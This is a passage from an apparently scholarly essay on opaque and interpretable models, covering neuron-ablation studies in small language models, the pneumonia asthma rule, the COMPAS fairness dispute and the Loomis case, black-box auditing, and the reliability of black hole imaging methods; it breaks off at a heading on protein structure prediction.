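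Control is a weaker test than prediction. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, and had the same effect on rephrased questions. Setting random neurons to zero had no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from a question about another country did almost nothing, when it should have changed the answer if these neurons held the model's knowledge of capitals. The neurons had nearly the same values for every question. The model needed that constant signal, but there was no evidence that it carried information about particular capitals.

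Yavuz's other experiment was more successful. It followed a demonstration by Goodfire, Cammarata's company, in which removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz used similar two-step questions and three smaller models. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and gave them the values they had when the model answered only the first step. This switched the model's preference to the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, and random neurons never did. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Between one and eight neurons were enough to cause the switch, and in 17 of the 28 cases two subsets with no neurons in common could each cause it. So the 12 neurons were a useful explanation but not the only one. The explanation was also narrow, since the same neurons had much less effect on other questions.

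How much uniqueness matters depends on how an explanation is used. A compact proof doesn't require it, because each of the 102 strategies gives a valid guarantee and the user can take the highest. But if a network has 85 circuits that can each do a task, disabling one may leave others intact, so an engineer who wants to remove that ability needs to know about all of them or find a part they share. A person who is owed the reason for a decision can do little with two expert reports if one traces the decision to the early layers and the other to the late ones.

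## Pneumonia risk and recidivism scores: a readable model and a secret one

Some models are simple enough to understand by reading them, without searching for circuits. In the 1990s, researchers who wanted to predict deaths from pneumonia chose a model they could read over their most accurate one, a neural network. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain that decision in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) and return to the problem with a better model that is still readable.

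### A rule about asthma

Hospitals would have used the model to admit patients at high risk of dying and treat the rest at home. On one group of patients, the network scored 0.86, while logistic regression, a readable method that gives every fact about a patient a fixed weight, scored 0.77. The score is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

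The team was also trying out a program that wrote its conclusions as rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so the researchers asked them about it. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually admitted asthmatic patients at once, often straight to intensive care, and people with asthma probably sought help sooner when they had trouble breathing. As a result, they died at a lower rate than other patients.

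The usual test of a model, on patients set aside before training, could not expose the problem because those patients had gone to the same hospitals and received the same care. Suppose that 5 per cent of asthmatic patients die when they get intensive care, and that 30 per cent would die at home. A model that predicts 5 per cent will match the test data, while one that predicts 30 per cent, which is the figure a hospital needs before it sends someone home, will look badly wrong. Testing on more of these patients would only strengthen the case for the dangerous model. If a hospital relied on that model to send asthmatic patients home, they would lose the intensive care that had kept their risk low, and the prediction would no longer be true.

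Caruana points out that an insurer should want the model to keep the asthma rule. The insurer needs to know how many customers will die under the care they normally get, and for that purpose the rule is correct. So even with full access to the model, nobody can tell whether the rule is a flaw without knowing what the model will be used for.

### Fifty-six graphs

The readable model of 2015 is a generalised additive model, which scores each fact about the patient separately and adds up the scores. Each score comes from a graph that a doctor can look at. The model has 56 graphs, 46 for single facts and ten for pairs of facts, such as age together with cancer. The total score is the logarithm of the odds of death, so a total of −2.2 means a risk of about 10 per cent. A temperature above 41.5 degrees adds at least one point, and one point would raise that risk to about 23 per cent.

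On 4,352 test patients the model scored 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, a much less readable method that combines many decision trees. Using a readable model did not reduce accuracy here, although it had reduced it considerably in the 1990s.

The asthma graph shows a lower risk for patients with asthma, and a doctor who looks through the graphs will notice it. The doctor can set that score to zero or redraw the graph without changing the rest of the model. Caruana warns that deleting asthma from the data would not solve the problem, presumably because a model trained on the remaining data could learn the same pattern from related facts, such as wheezing. The graphs also showed lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the team in the 1990s had not noticed. Another graph had no heart rates between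 40 and 120, because whoever compiled the records had entered normal rates as 0.

Someone with only black-box access to the neural network could have found the asthma problem by entering a patient's record twice, once with asthma marked "no" and once with it marked "yes", and comparing the two predicted risks. This comparison would reveal the problem when the test data did not, because it shows how the model treats asthma regardless of what happened to real patients. Repeating it for each of the 46 facts would take very little time.

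It is hard to know what to test for. The researchers thought of asthma only because another model, trained on the same data, contained the rule in readable form, and they inferred that the network must have learned it too. Caruana and colleagues list several ways to repair the network, but say that the team rejected it because of possible problems that nobody knew about. For instance, if doctors treat pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. A tester who varied one fact at a time would catch that, but a network can also respond to combinations of facts, and 46 yes-or-no facts have about 70 trillion combinations. The additive model can't respond to any combination beyond its ten pairs, so a reader can check the whole model by checking its 56 graphs.

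The graphs do not show why a pattern exists. Doctors who knew how hospitals treat asthma supplied the explanation about intensive care. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading the graphs as causal. For example, the risk jumps at about age 67 and again at 86. The first jump might reflect retirement. The second might reflect a difference in how doctors treat the very old, but it could also be an accident of the data.

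### Testing a secret score

Courts in many parts of the United States use COMPAS, a score from 1 to 10 that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its formula is a trade secret of Northpointe, the company that sells it, which now trades as equivant. Northpointe gave reporters the basics of the formula, which considers education and employment, but according to ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) it did not disclose the calculations.

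*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, tested the score against defendants' later records. Through a public records request, reporters obtained the scores of everyone Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They matched the scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and looked for new arrests within two years. They counted any score above 4 as "higher risk". The reporters had less than black-box access, because they could not get scores for defendants of their own choosing.

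| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of those not arrested again who had a higher-risk score | 45% (805 of 1,795) | 23% (349 of 1,488) |
| Share of those arrested again who had a low-risk score | 28% (532 of 1,901) | 48% (461 of 966) |
| Share of those with a higher-risk score who were arrested again | 63% (1,369 of 2,174) | 59% (505 of 854) |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Northpointe replied with the kind of comparison in the third row, which shows that a higher-risk score means about the same thing for both groups. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016) also defended the score in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* and accused ProPublica of faulty statistics.

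### Why both sides had the right numbers

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that the two results are connected. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses a formula that holds for any method of sorting people into high and low risk:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. Precision is the share of people labeled high-risk who reoffend, and the miss rate is the share of reoffenders labeled low-risk. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders labeled high-risk.

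Suppose that 50 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B reoffend, and that a score has a precision of 60 per cent and a miss rate of 40 per cent in both groups.

| Out of 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend and have a high-risk label (60% of the row above) | 300 | 180 |
| Have a high-risk label (the row above is 60% of this) | 500 | 300 |
| Have the label but do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
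| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A law-abiding member of group A is more than twice as likely to get a high-risk label as a law-abiding member of group B, although the score treats the groups identically by Northpointe's standard. Giving the label to 160 more people in group B who will not reoffend would remove the difference, but the label would then be right only 39 per cent of the time in that group. Lowering group A's false positive rate to 17 per cent while keeping the precision at 60 per cent would also remove it, but the score would then miss 74 per cent of group A's reoffenders. If the base rates differ, the conflict disappears only when the high-risk label is never wrong.

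In the Broward County data, the recidivism rate was 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. Because these rates differed, a score with equal precision for both groups had to have unequal error rates of some kind. ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about what fairness requires, not about these figures. The dispute was over whether people who will not reoffend should face the same risk of a high-risk label regardless of race, or whether a label should mean the same likelihood of reoffending for everyone.

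Publishing the formula for COMPAS could not have settled this, because Chouldechova's equation applies equally to public rules. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, found that a model based only on a defendant's age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. Chouldechova notes that fairness is an ethical concept and that the harm depends on how courts use a score. A false positive does much more damage if it leads to a longer sentence than if it leads to an offer of help.

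The base rates also raise questions that studying the score cannot answer. They count arrests, so if the police arrest black people more often for the same behaviour, part of the gap between 51 and 39 per cent comes from policing. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had made a mistake in assembling its two-year data and kept too many reoffenders. The mistake inflates the base rates and the precision, but it does not affect the first two rows of ProPublica's table, because each row is calculated only from people who reoffended or only from people who did not.

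### Guessing the formula from outside

ProPublica also tried to work out whether race itself affected the score. Its reporters fitted a statistical model that predicted a defendant's risk category from race, age, sex, past crimes and later arrests. With the other factors held equal, black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. For the separate score that predicts violent crime, the figure was 77 per cent.

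This was a claim about what goes on inside COMPAS, and Rudin and colleagues argue that it rested on a bad guess about age. ProPublica had sorted defendants into three age groups: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. To find the real effect of age, Rudin and colleagues plotted scores against age for people with no criminal history before their current arrest, who should have the lowest possible score for their age. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives a formula in which each extra year lowers the score by a fixed amount. The lowest scores should therefore have formed a straight line, but they formed a curve that fell steeply for the young and then flattened.

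By their estimate, a defendant's raw violence score falls by about 0.92 between the ages of 18 and 24, but by only 0.14 between 24 and 26. ProPublica's model put 18- and 24-year-olds in the same age group and 26-year-olds in a different one. Race and age are correlated in the Broward County data. If the black defendants in an age group were younger on average than the white ones, the model would have attributed part of the effect of youth to race.

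Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their estimate of the effect of age from the general score and tried to predict the remainder. Adding race to their best model reduced its typical error only from 0.521 to 0.506. They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. This criticism does not affect ProPublica's table of error rates, which involves no assumption about the formula.

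Rudin, Wang and Coker's reconstruction is also an inference from outside. They had none of the answers about work, education or drug use that feed into the scores, and they acknowledge that only Northpointe can check their hypotheses. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), they quote Northpointe's reply that the published formula is an informal description that leaves out "appropriate variable transformations", and they take this as a sign that they were right about the curve. The 2018 draft of their original paper wrongly said that ProPublica's reporters had assumed a straight-line effect of age. They could correct this in the published version because ProPublica had released its data and code. With the code for COMPAS, anyone could have settled the question about age in minutes, but finding out whether its questions about jobs act as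 a substitute for race would still have required data about defendants.

### What the court said about secrecy

Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, challenged the secrecy of COMPAS in court. The state said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances* reports that the judge who sentenced him to six years in prison cited a COMPAS report that rated him a high risk. Loomis argued that the secrecy violated his right to due process because he could not contest the score's scientific validity without knowing how it worked. He also objected to its use of gender.

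The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him unanimously in July 2016. It found no violation because the judge had relied on independent factors and the score had not decided the sentence. The court required warnings for judges but did not order Northpointe to disclose anything. MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016) reports that judges must be told that some studies raise the possibility that COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk, and that nobody has tested it on Wisconsin's population. Judges must also be told that the company has kept the weighting of the factors secret. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

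Brandon Garrett, a law professor quoted by Rudin and colleagues, finds the ruling ironic because the court relied on judges to discount the score where appropriate, but a judge knows no more than the defence about how COMPAS calculates it. If a defendant has just completed a drug treatment programme, a judge who does not know how many points the score gives for age or past crimes cannot tell how much weight to give the programme against those factors. Northpointe answers that every agency using its tools has full access to the logic and the scoring, but Rudin and colleagues reply that the person being scored does not have that access.

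Secrecy also makes mistakes in individual scores hard to find. Rudin and colleagues list people whose scores look too low, including one with 22 arrests, 40 charges and a record of armed robbery who got the lowest possible score for violence. They can't tell whether someone mistyped an entry, the program made an error, or the formula really gives that result. They suggest that if staff enter 1 per cent of answers wrongly, a questionnaire with more than 100 questions will usually contain an error. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objects that most of the 137 questions aren't used in the risk score. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violence score uses at most 26. With 26 questions and the same 1 per cent error rate, about 23 per cent of violence scores would still rely on at least one wrong answer.

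### Is a readable model necessary?

Rudin argues that courts and hospitals should not use opaque models for serious decisions when a readable one would work as well. For predicting reoffending, she and her colleagues cite several studies in which very simple rules were as accurate as complicated machine learning. One rule predicts an arrest if the defendant is a man aged 19 or 20, is aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors at any age. They don't recommend the rule, but they value being able to criticise it. For example, a reader can see at once that the rule stops predicting an arrest for a man with no record when he turns 21.

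Rudin and colleagues also regard transparency as a form of fairness in itself, because it lets defendants check the calculation and lets the public debate the factors. They argue that academics have been willing to develop equally good models for free, in response to the usual defence of trade secrets, that companies need them to make research worthwhile.

Rudin (2019) does not accept an explanation of an opaque model as a substitute for a readable model. She reasons that the explanation must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the model, people could use it and discard the model. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, is more tolerant, arguing that an approximation can help people understand an opaque model without being entirely true, as idealised models do in science. The risk of relying on an approximation is shown by the statistical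 model of COMPAS that ProPublica built to examine the role of race. Rudin and colleagues agree that it predicted the scores well, but it may have been wrong about race.

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want it as a means to something else, such as a justified belief or a decision free of discrimination. She thinks it is a mistake to call opacity "the problem", because interpretability is only one possible way to get those things and there may be better ones. For example, a record of accurate results can justify relying on an algorithm, and auditors can look for discrimination in its outputs and training data.

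ProPublica's table supports Krishnan's view, because ProPublica measured unequal errors without interpreting COMPAS. The pneumonia network is a harder case for her, since its excellent record of accuracy would have justified a dangerous policy. She could reply that the team did not know how hospitals had treated the patients, and could have found out by asking doctors, without reading any model. But nobody had thought to ask about chest pain until they noticed it in a graph. Interpretability gave the researchers an easy way to find out which questions to ask the doctors, though it was not their ultimate aim.

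Her argument is weakest when the person affected wants to contest a decision. Loomis needed to know what had counted against him and by how much, and he could not learn that from a good record of accuracy across thousands of other defendants. Páez adds that explanations don't automatically produce trust either. Trusting an output means deciding to act on it, and people with the same information may decide differently because some have more to lose.

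### Are people any more transparent?

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics hold algorithms to a higher standard than people. A judge explains a sentence by giving reasons, such as the seriousness of the crime. Nobody expects the judge to describe what happened in their brain, and people are often wrong about what influenced them. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that an algorithm's decisions should also have to be explained in terms of reasons, but that it is too much to demand its detailed inner workings.

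The argument applies better to neural networks than to COMPAS. Loomis wanted to know how the facts about him counted toward his score, which is close to what a judge's stated reasons are supposed to provide and nothing like a brain scan. A company can also easily publish its formula, which a judge could not do with the workings of a brain.

There are also reasons to ask more of an algorithm. A higher court can review a judge's reasoning, and a judge's odd habits affect only the cases in one courtroom, but a mistake in a formula recurs in every court that uses it. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied to Zerilli and colleagues in 2022 that some situations justify a double standard. Rudin and colleagues agree that judges are black boxes, and think that judges without statistics are more biased and less consistent than a good score. They see this as a reason to give judges a score they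 can read.

### What an audit is for

Casper and colleagues, who set out the levels of access to a model, argue that a rigorous audit needs more than black-box access. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms from outside, answered their five main criticisms in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe.

| Criticism of black-box audits | O'Neil's answer |
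|---|---|
| There are too many possible inputs to learn how a system behaves in general | Her audits use all the historical data they can get, which shows how the system treated real people. Understanding is an unattainable goal, even for the programmers |
| Auditors cannot study the parts separately | True, but an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, not where |
| A system may pass tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way | The reasoning does not matter if the system consistently passes a good set of tests |
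| Explanations obtained from outside are often unreliable | True, because explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense |
| The results give little help with repairs | True, but repairs are an engineer's job, and an auditor who also did them would have a conflict of interest |

O'Neil is right about systems already in use when the question is whether they have harmed a particular group. ProPublica needed only scores and arrest records to show which kinds of error affected which groups. Its claim about why the scores differed was more doubtful. O'Neil is also right that the people who find a harm don't have to repair it. But an auditor still needs a standard of harm, and the dispute over COMPAS showed that two competent auditors can reach opposite verdicts from the same table.

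O'Neil's reliance on historical data is a weakness when a system is new. The neural network would have passed an audit based on the pneumonia records, because asthmatic patients in those records did survive more often. An audit of outcomes would have found the flaw only after hospitals had started sending such patients home. Another black-box method, testing the network on an invented patient identical to a real one except for asthma, would have revealed the flaw beforehand. O'Neil sees avoiding invented inputs as an advantage of her audits.

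Casper and colleagues are right about failures that no record contains. They also warn that a developer who knows the tests can change how a system behaves on them without fixing the underlying fault. O'Neil's condition that the system must pass *consistently* offers some protection if auditors keep monitoring the system with new data, but this monitoring cannot show how it would respond to a case that has not yet come up. Other researchers have since measured how much access to internals helps auditors of language models.

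O'Neil's harsh verdict on explanations is right about those guessed from a model's outputs, such as ProPublica's account of race, but not about the additive pneumonia model, whose graphs are the calculation itself. An audit showing that recidivism scores are fair on average doesn't help a defendant who suspects that a typing error affected his score, because checking that requires running the formula on his correct answers.

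A company can let auditors inspect its formula without publishing it. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could inspect models on the developer's premises under a duty of confidentiality, and compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear sites. A court-appointed expert could have checked Loomis's score this way without revealing anything to Northpointe's competitors, though Loomis would still have had to trust the expert's findings.

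## Black hole images: trusting a method without opening it

A court may owe a defendant the reasons for his score, but no one is owed such an explanation for an image of a black hole, so astronomers can judge an opaque method mainly by whether its results are correct. Some philosophers argue that astronomers can establish this without knowing how the method works.

### Many images fit the data

The Event Horizon Telescope (EHT) is a network of radio telescopes around the world that observe the same object at once. Together they can make out details about as fine as a single Earth-sized telescope could. In 2019 the EHT collaboration published the first image of a black hole's shadow, a dark patch inside a glowing ring at the centre of the galaxy M87. It published an image of the Milky Way's central black hole, Sagittarius A*, in 2022.

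Each pair of telescopes measures how strongly the source's brightness varies in stripes of one width and direction. Telescopes further apart measure narrower stripes. Measurements for every width and direction would determine the image completely, but the eight telescopes that observed in 2017 form only 28 pairs. Each pair measures more widths and directions as the Earth turns, but most of the information is still missing.

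Suppose the sky were a single row of four pixels. One measurement gives the total brightness, 8. Another shows that pixels 1 and 3 together are as bright as pixels 2 and 4 together, so each pair adds up to 4. The rows 2, 2, 2, 2 and 0, 4, 4, 0 both fit, and so does 6, 2, −2, 2. An algorithm can rule out the last by assuming that brightness is never negative. The remaining rows fit the data equally well, so an algorithm designed to favour smooth images will produce 2, 2, 2, 2, while one designed to favour compact images will produce a row with two bright neighbours, such as 0, 4, 4, 0.

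To keep such assumptions from deciding the result, the EHT collaboration used several algorithms, each with many different settings. Doboszewski and Elder note that the simulated data used to prepare some of the algorithms included discs and pairs of blobs as well as rings, which widened the range of shapes those algorithms could handle. Most of the resulting images showed a ring. The positions of bright spots on the ring varied with the method, so the astronomers did not trust them. They sorted the images of Sagittarius A* into four groups, one of which had no ring, but the results as a whole strongly favoured a ring.

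### Faster and sharper methods

The EHT collects data faster than astronomers can analyse it. The image from the 2018 observations of M87 appeared in 2024, and the one from 2021 appeared in 2025. The network observes for about a week a year, and a planned extension would raise this to about three months and later to the whole year. Machine learning could speed up the analysis, but the collaboration has not yet used it for its official images.

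One candidate, R2D2, was developed for a different radio telescope, the Very Large Array. It uses a series of neural networks, each improving the previous one's image. Astronomers can look at the intermediate images, but each network is still opaque. In another method, α-DPI, a neural network proposes many possible sizes and shapes for the glowing ring. An ordinary calculation then weights each proposal by how well it fits the telescope data. Proposals that fit poorly therefore have little effect on the result, but the calculation cannot add a shape that the network never proposed.

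The best-known method is PRIMO. Lia Medeiros and colleagues used it in *The Image of the M87 Black Hole Reconstructed with PRIMO* (2023) to make an image of M87's black hole from the 2017 data that is about twice as sharp as the original. The team had warned in *Principal-Component Interferometric Modeling (PRIMO), an Algorithm for EHT Data I* (2022) that the usual assumptions may not suit black holes, because simulations predict steep changes in brightness. PRIMO instead learns its assumptions from 30,720 simulated snapshots of black holes. It reduces them to a set of standard components and finds the mixture that best fits the observations. Each component links coarse features to fine ones, so once the data determine the coarse features, PRIMO can fill in details too fine for the telescopes to detect. If every simulated row of four pixels had its bright pixels in the middle, PRIMO would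 return 0, 4, 4, 0.

An expert can follow what PRIMO's algorithm does, and it does not use a neural network. The opaque part is the simulations it learns from, which calculate the motion of hot, magnetised gas (plasma) around a black hole.

### The trouble with the plasma

When the EHT collaboration compared such simulations with eleven observed facts about Sagittarius A*, including its size and how quickly its brightness varies, none of the standard models matched all eleven. Two matched the nine that didn't concern variability. Six less conventional models passed every test at first, but each failed at least one when the astronomers ran the simulations for longer.

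The astronomers do not know what is wrong. The models may leave out some of the physics, one of the eleven facts may be mistaken, or the computer may be solving the equations too roughly. Doboszewski and Elder consider this the most worrying opacity in black hole imaging, and it is similar to the difficulty climate modellers have in deciding which part of a model is at fault. It affects what astronomers infer from the EHT's published images about the black hole and its gas, as well as any imaging method that learns from the simulations. It does not affect the published images themselves, because the algorithms behind them do not assume that the simulations are right.

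There is less reason to worry about M87, where a clear class of simulations reproduces the observations. PRIMO has also done well in tests. After training on simulations of black holes with one spin rate, it could still reconstruct black holes with other spin rates. It could even reconstruct them after training on random blobs, though it then needed more components. These are all black-box tests. Following PRIMO's every step would not show whether the simulated gas behaves like real gas.

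### Justified by reliability

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, give a general defence of relying on computations that nobody can follow. They start from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a good cup of espresso makes another good cup likely only if the machine is reliable. Under Durán and Formanek's view, *computational reliabilism*, a person who believes a result because a reliable simulation produced it is justified in believing it, even without following the steps.

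Goldman's theory does not require the person to know that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek think scientists need reasons for saying that it is, and they list four.

| Ground | What it involves | An example from black hole imaging |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Checking that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements | An algorithm recovers a known shape from simulated telescope data |
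| Robustness | Checking whether different models give the same result | Several algorithms produce a ring |
| History of successes and failures | Using techniques that have worked before | Radio astronomers routinely use an algorithm called CLEAN |
| Expert knowledge | Relying on specialists to choose the assumptions and judge the results | Astronomers assume that brightness is never negative |

They consider expert knowledge weak on its own and verification and validation much stronger. To illustrate robustness, they cite two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy that agreed closely on when infections would peak, although the share of people infected was 5 to 10 per cent higher in one. The agreement supports the predicted timing of the epidemic better than its predicted size.

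The grounds must be reliable too. For instance, if a simulation depends on random numbers, a faulty random number generator can spoil the results even when everything else is correct. Checking the generator requires another method, which may itself need checking. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain of checks ends.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to medicine and argue that transparency has a similar problem. If a second algorithm explains how an opaque one recognises skin cancer, a doctor needs a reason to believe the explanation, and the second algorithm may be just as opaque. This is a good objection to explanations added afterwards, but it does not apply to models that people can read directly, such as the additive one for pneumonia.

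They also say that a justified belief is not enough reason to treat a patient, because doctors still have to work out which action is desirable. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of the pair's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), the pair reply that their list of grounds can be extended, and that doctors should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and whether the input data are good.

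### More than a good score

A high test score does not make an algorithm reliable in these philosophers' sense. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It scored 0.954 on the scale used for the pneumonia models, where guessing scores 0.5. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggested that the original result was not mere memorisation. Durán still considers it unreliable, because who is a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection to anything researchers know about crime.

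He therefore sorts the grounds for reliability into three types: technical performance, connection to established science, and scrutiny by other people, including debate after a result appears. In 2020 an AI system from BenevolentAI helped researchers identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other scientists warned that the drug could weaken some patients' defences against viruses, and the debate helped establish which patients should not take it. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes such scrutiny as a way of keeping reliability open to challenge and correction.

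These grounds require much more than black-box access. A user has to know how the developers chose the data, what science they built in and how earlier versions failed, which is outside-the-box information. Looking inside might also have helped with the face classifier. Durán concedes in a footnote that a defender of explanation tools could use them to show that the network ignored everything scientifically relevant.

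### Four conditions

Doboszewski and Elder turn this general approach into four conditions for astronomers. The training data should cover a wide range of physical possibilities, and scientists should track any bias their choices introduce. They should also test the method on questions they have already answered by other means. If they meet these three conditions, they can use an opaque method for more observations of the same kind, such as monitoring M87's ring from year to year. They can use it for anything new only if its results also agree with those of independent methods.

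Their model case is a search for asteroids in old images from the Hubble Space Telescope. Volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails, and an opaque classifier trained on their work then reported 2,487 more. Scientists examined these and confirmed 1,701, so they could tell which reports to believe without opening the classifier. But checking the reports does not show how many trails the classifier missed, which matters for estimating the total number of asteroids.

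PRIMO does not easily meet the fourth condition. It uses the same 2017 observations as the earlier images, and its simulations assume a mass for M87's black hole that comes partly from the EHT's 2019 analysis. Agreement between its image and the earlier ones is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between methods that share no data or assumptions. Doboszewski and Elder also advise against drawing conclusions from details finer than the telescopes can resolve. Medeiros and colleagues published a second version of their image, blurred to the telescopes' resolution, which avoids this problem.

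### How far a good record reaches

An algorithm that has worked before may not work under new conditions. The network that replaced a climate model's cloud calculations failed when the sea became much warmer than in training. Cosmologists trained a network on 2,000 simulated universes, and it could estimate how much matter a universe contained to within about 10 per cent from the properties of a single galaxy. But a network trained on galaxies from one family of simulations, IllustrisTNG, failed on galaxies from another, SIMBA. Because the network was opaque, the researchers could not easily tell which difference between the simulations was responsible.

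Durán answers this objection by treating reliability as what an algorithm would usually do over an appropriate range of cases, rather than its record so far, and an algorithm may be reliable only locally. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations came close to those of local doctors. It is hard to know the appropriate range beforehand, and Buijsman and Durán acknowledge that computational reliabilism does not say how to find it. Doboszewski and Elder avoid the problem by restricting opaque methods to explored territory unless there is an independent check. This is safe, but it rules out many of the uses for which scientists most want a new method.

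Even for the kinds of source it has been tested on, an algorithm has no single degree of reliability. Suppose astronomers test one on 900 simulated rings and 100 simulated discs. It shows a ring for 99 per cent of the rings and, wrongly, for 40 per cent of the discs. When it shows a ring in these tests, it is right about 96 per cent of the time. If half of all real sources were discs, that figure would be about 71 per cent, and for discs alone it would be zero. Epistemologists call this the *generality problem*. The process that produces a belief belongs to many types at once, each with its own reliability, and the theory does not specify which type counts.

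Reliabilists can reply that scientists should report the error rates for rings and discs separately. That helps, but astronomers still need to know how common discs are, which may be what they were trying to find out. An independent method makes the frequency of discs matter less. If a second algorithm has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently, and both show a ring, the figure of 71 per cent rises to 86, but it stays at 71 if the second algorithm always makes the same mistakes as the first.

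Some questions have no independent check, such as whether the finest details in PRIMO's image are real. Doboszewski and Elder would treat these details as tentative predictions of what better telescopes will see. Their caution is reasonable, because in 2014 a team using the BICEP2 telescope at the South Pole announced signs of gravitational waves from the early universe, and other scientists could not reproduce the finding. Caution also follows from computational reliabilism, under which nobody can claim to be justified in believing a process's results without grounds for calling the process reliable. The objection therefore does not refute the theory, but the theory cannot make an opaque method trustworthy where testing is impossible.

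### Who answers for the result

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, objects that science needs trust as well as reliability. Modern research is so specialised that scientists have to accept colleagues' work that they can't check. Following other philosophers, she distinguishes trusting someone from relying on something. A colleague who invents data betrays the people who trusted her, but a broken thermometer is only a disappointment. Scientists can use instruments they don't understand because they trust the people who do. But if nobody fully understands an AI system, nobody can take full, informed responsibility for how it works, and the system can't take responsibility for itself. Koskinen thinks that Durán and Formanek describe scientists' practice well but leave out responsibility.

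One reply is that people can take responsibility for the tests. An astronomer who reports that an algorithm correctly recovered a disc can be honest or dishonest, so colleagues can trust her in the full sense. Koskinen would answer that a system's training may also settle questions of value, such as how many false alarms to accept in order to miss fewer real cases. But researchers can measure both kinds of error from outside, and someone can take responsibility for accepting them. The reply is weaker for choices that nobody has thought to measure.

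Ratti argues in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* that even when scientists cannot interpret what a machine learning system has learned, they can keep meaningful control over other important parts of it. He treats control as a matter of degree. It increases as a method responds better to the standards of its field, and as scientists can better explain how it reached a result. That makes Koskinen's demand for full understanding look too strict, though Ratti accepts that some errors remain hard to foresee, as when a network may detect cancer from marks on an image that are unrelated to the disease.

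Zerilli and colleagues thought that critics hold algorithms to a higher standard than they hold judges, since human minds are opaque too. Koskinen replies that science does not accept a hunch as a justification. A researcher has to give public reasons that others can examine, however she reached her conclusion. By the same standard, the reason for believing in an asteroid trail can be the expert's examination of the image rather than the classifier's report. Koskinen agrees that opaque tools are harmless when they only suggest ideas that scientists then justify by other means. She objects when the tool's output is itself the justification, as it would be for PRIMO's finest details.

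The history of the microscope casts doubt on her assumption that somebody has always understood the instrument. Biologists had used microscopes for about two centuries before the physicist Ernst Abbe explained, in the 1870s, how diffraction forms their images. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in 1983 that people have good reasons to believe what they see through a microscope even if they know little of the theory. One reason is that a manufacturer can draw a grid, shrink it until it is invisible to the naked eye, and see the same grid again under the microscope. Another is that microscopes that work on different physical principles show the same structures in a cell.

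The comparison supports computational reliabilism, but a lens fails in more regular ways than a neural network does. Koskinen describes a small printed patch that makes image classifiers label almost any scene a toaster. A microscope that has shown one grid correctly will not fail that way on the next. Biologists can also stain or inject a cell and watch what changes, but astronomers cannot interfere with a black hole or make one of known shape. They have to test their algorithms on simulated sources, which can include only the shapes that someone has thought of.

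## Protein structure prediction: whether an opaque model can explain

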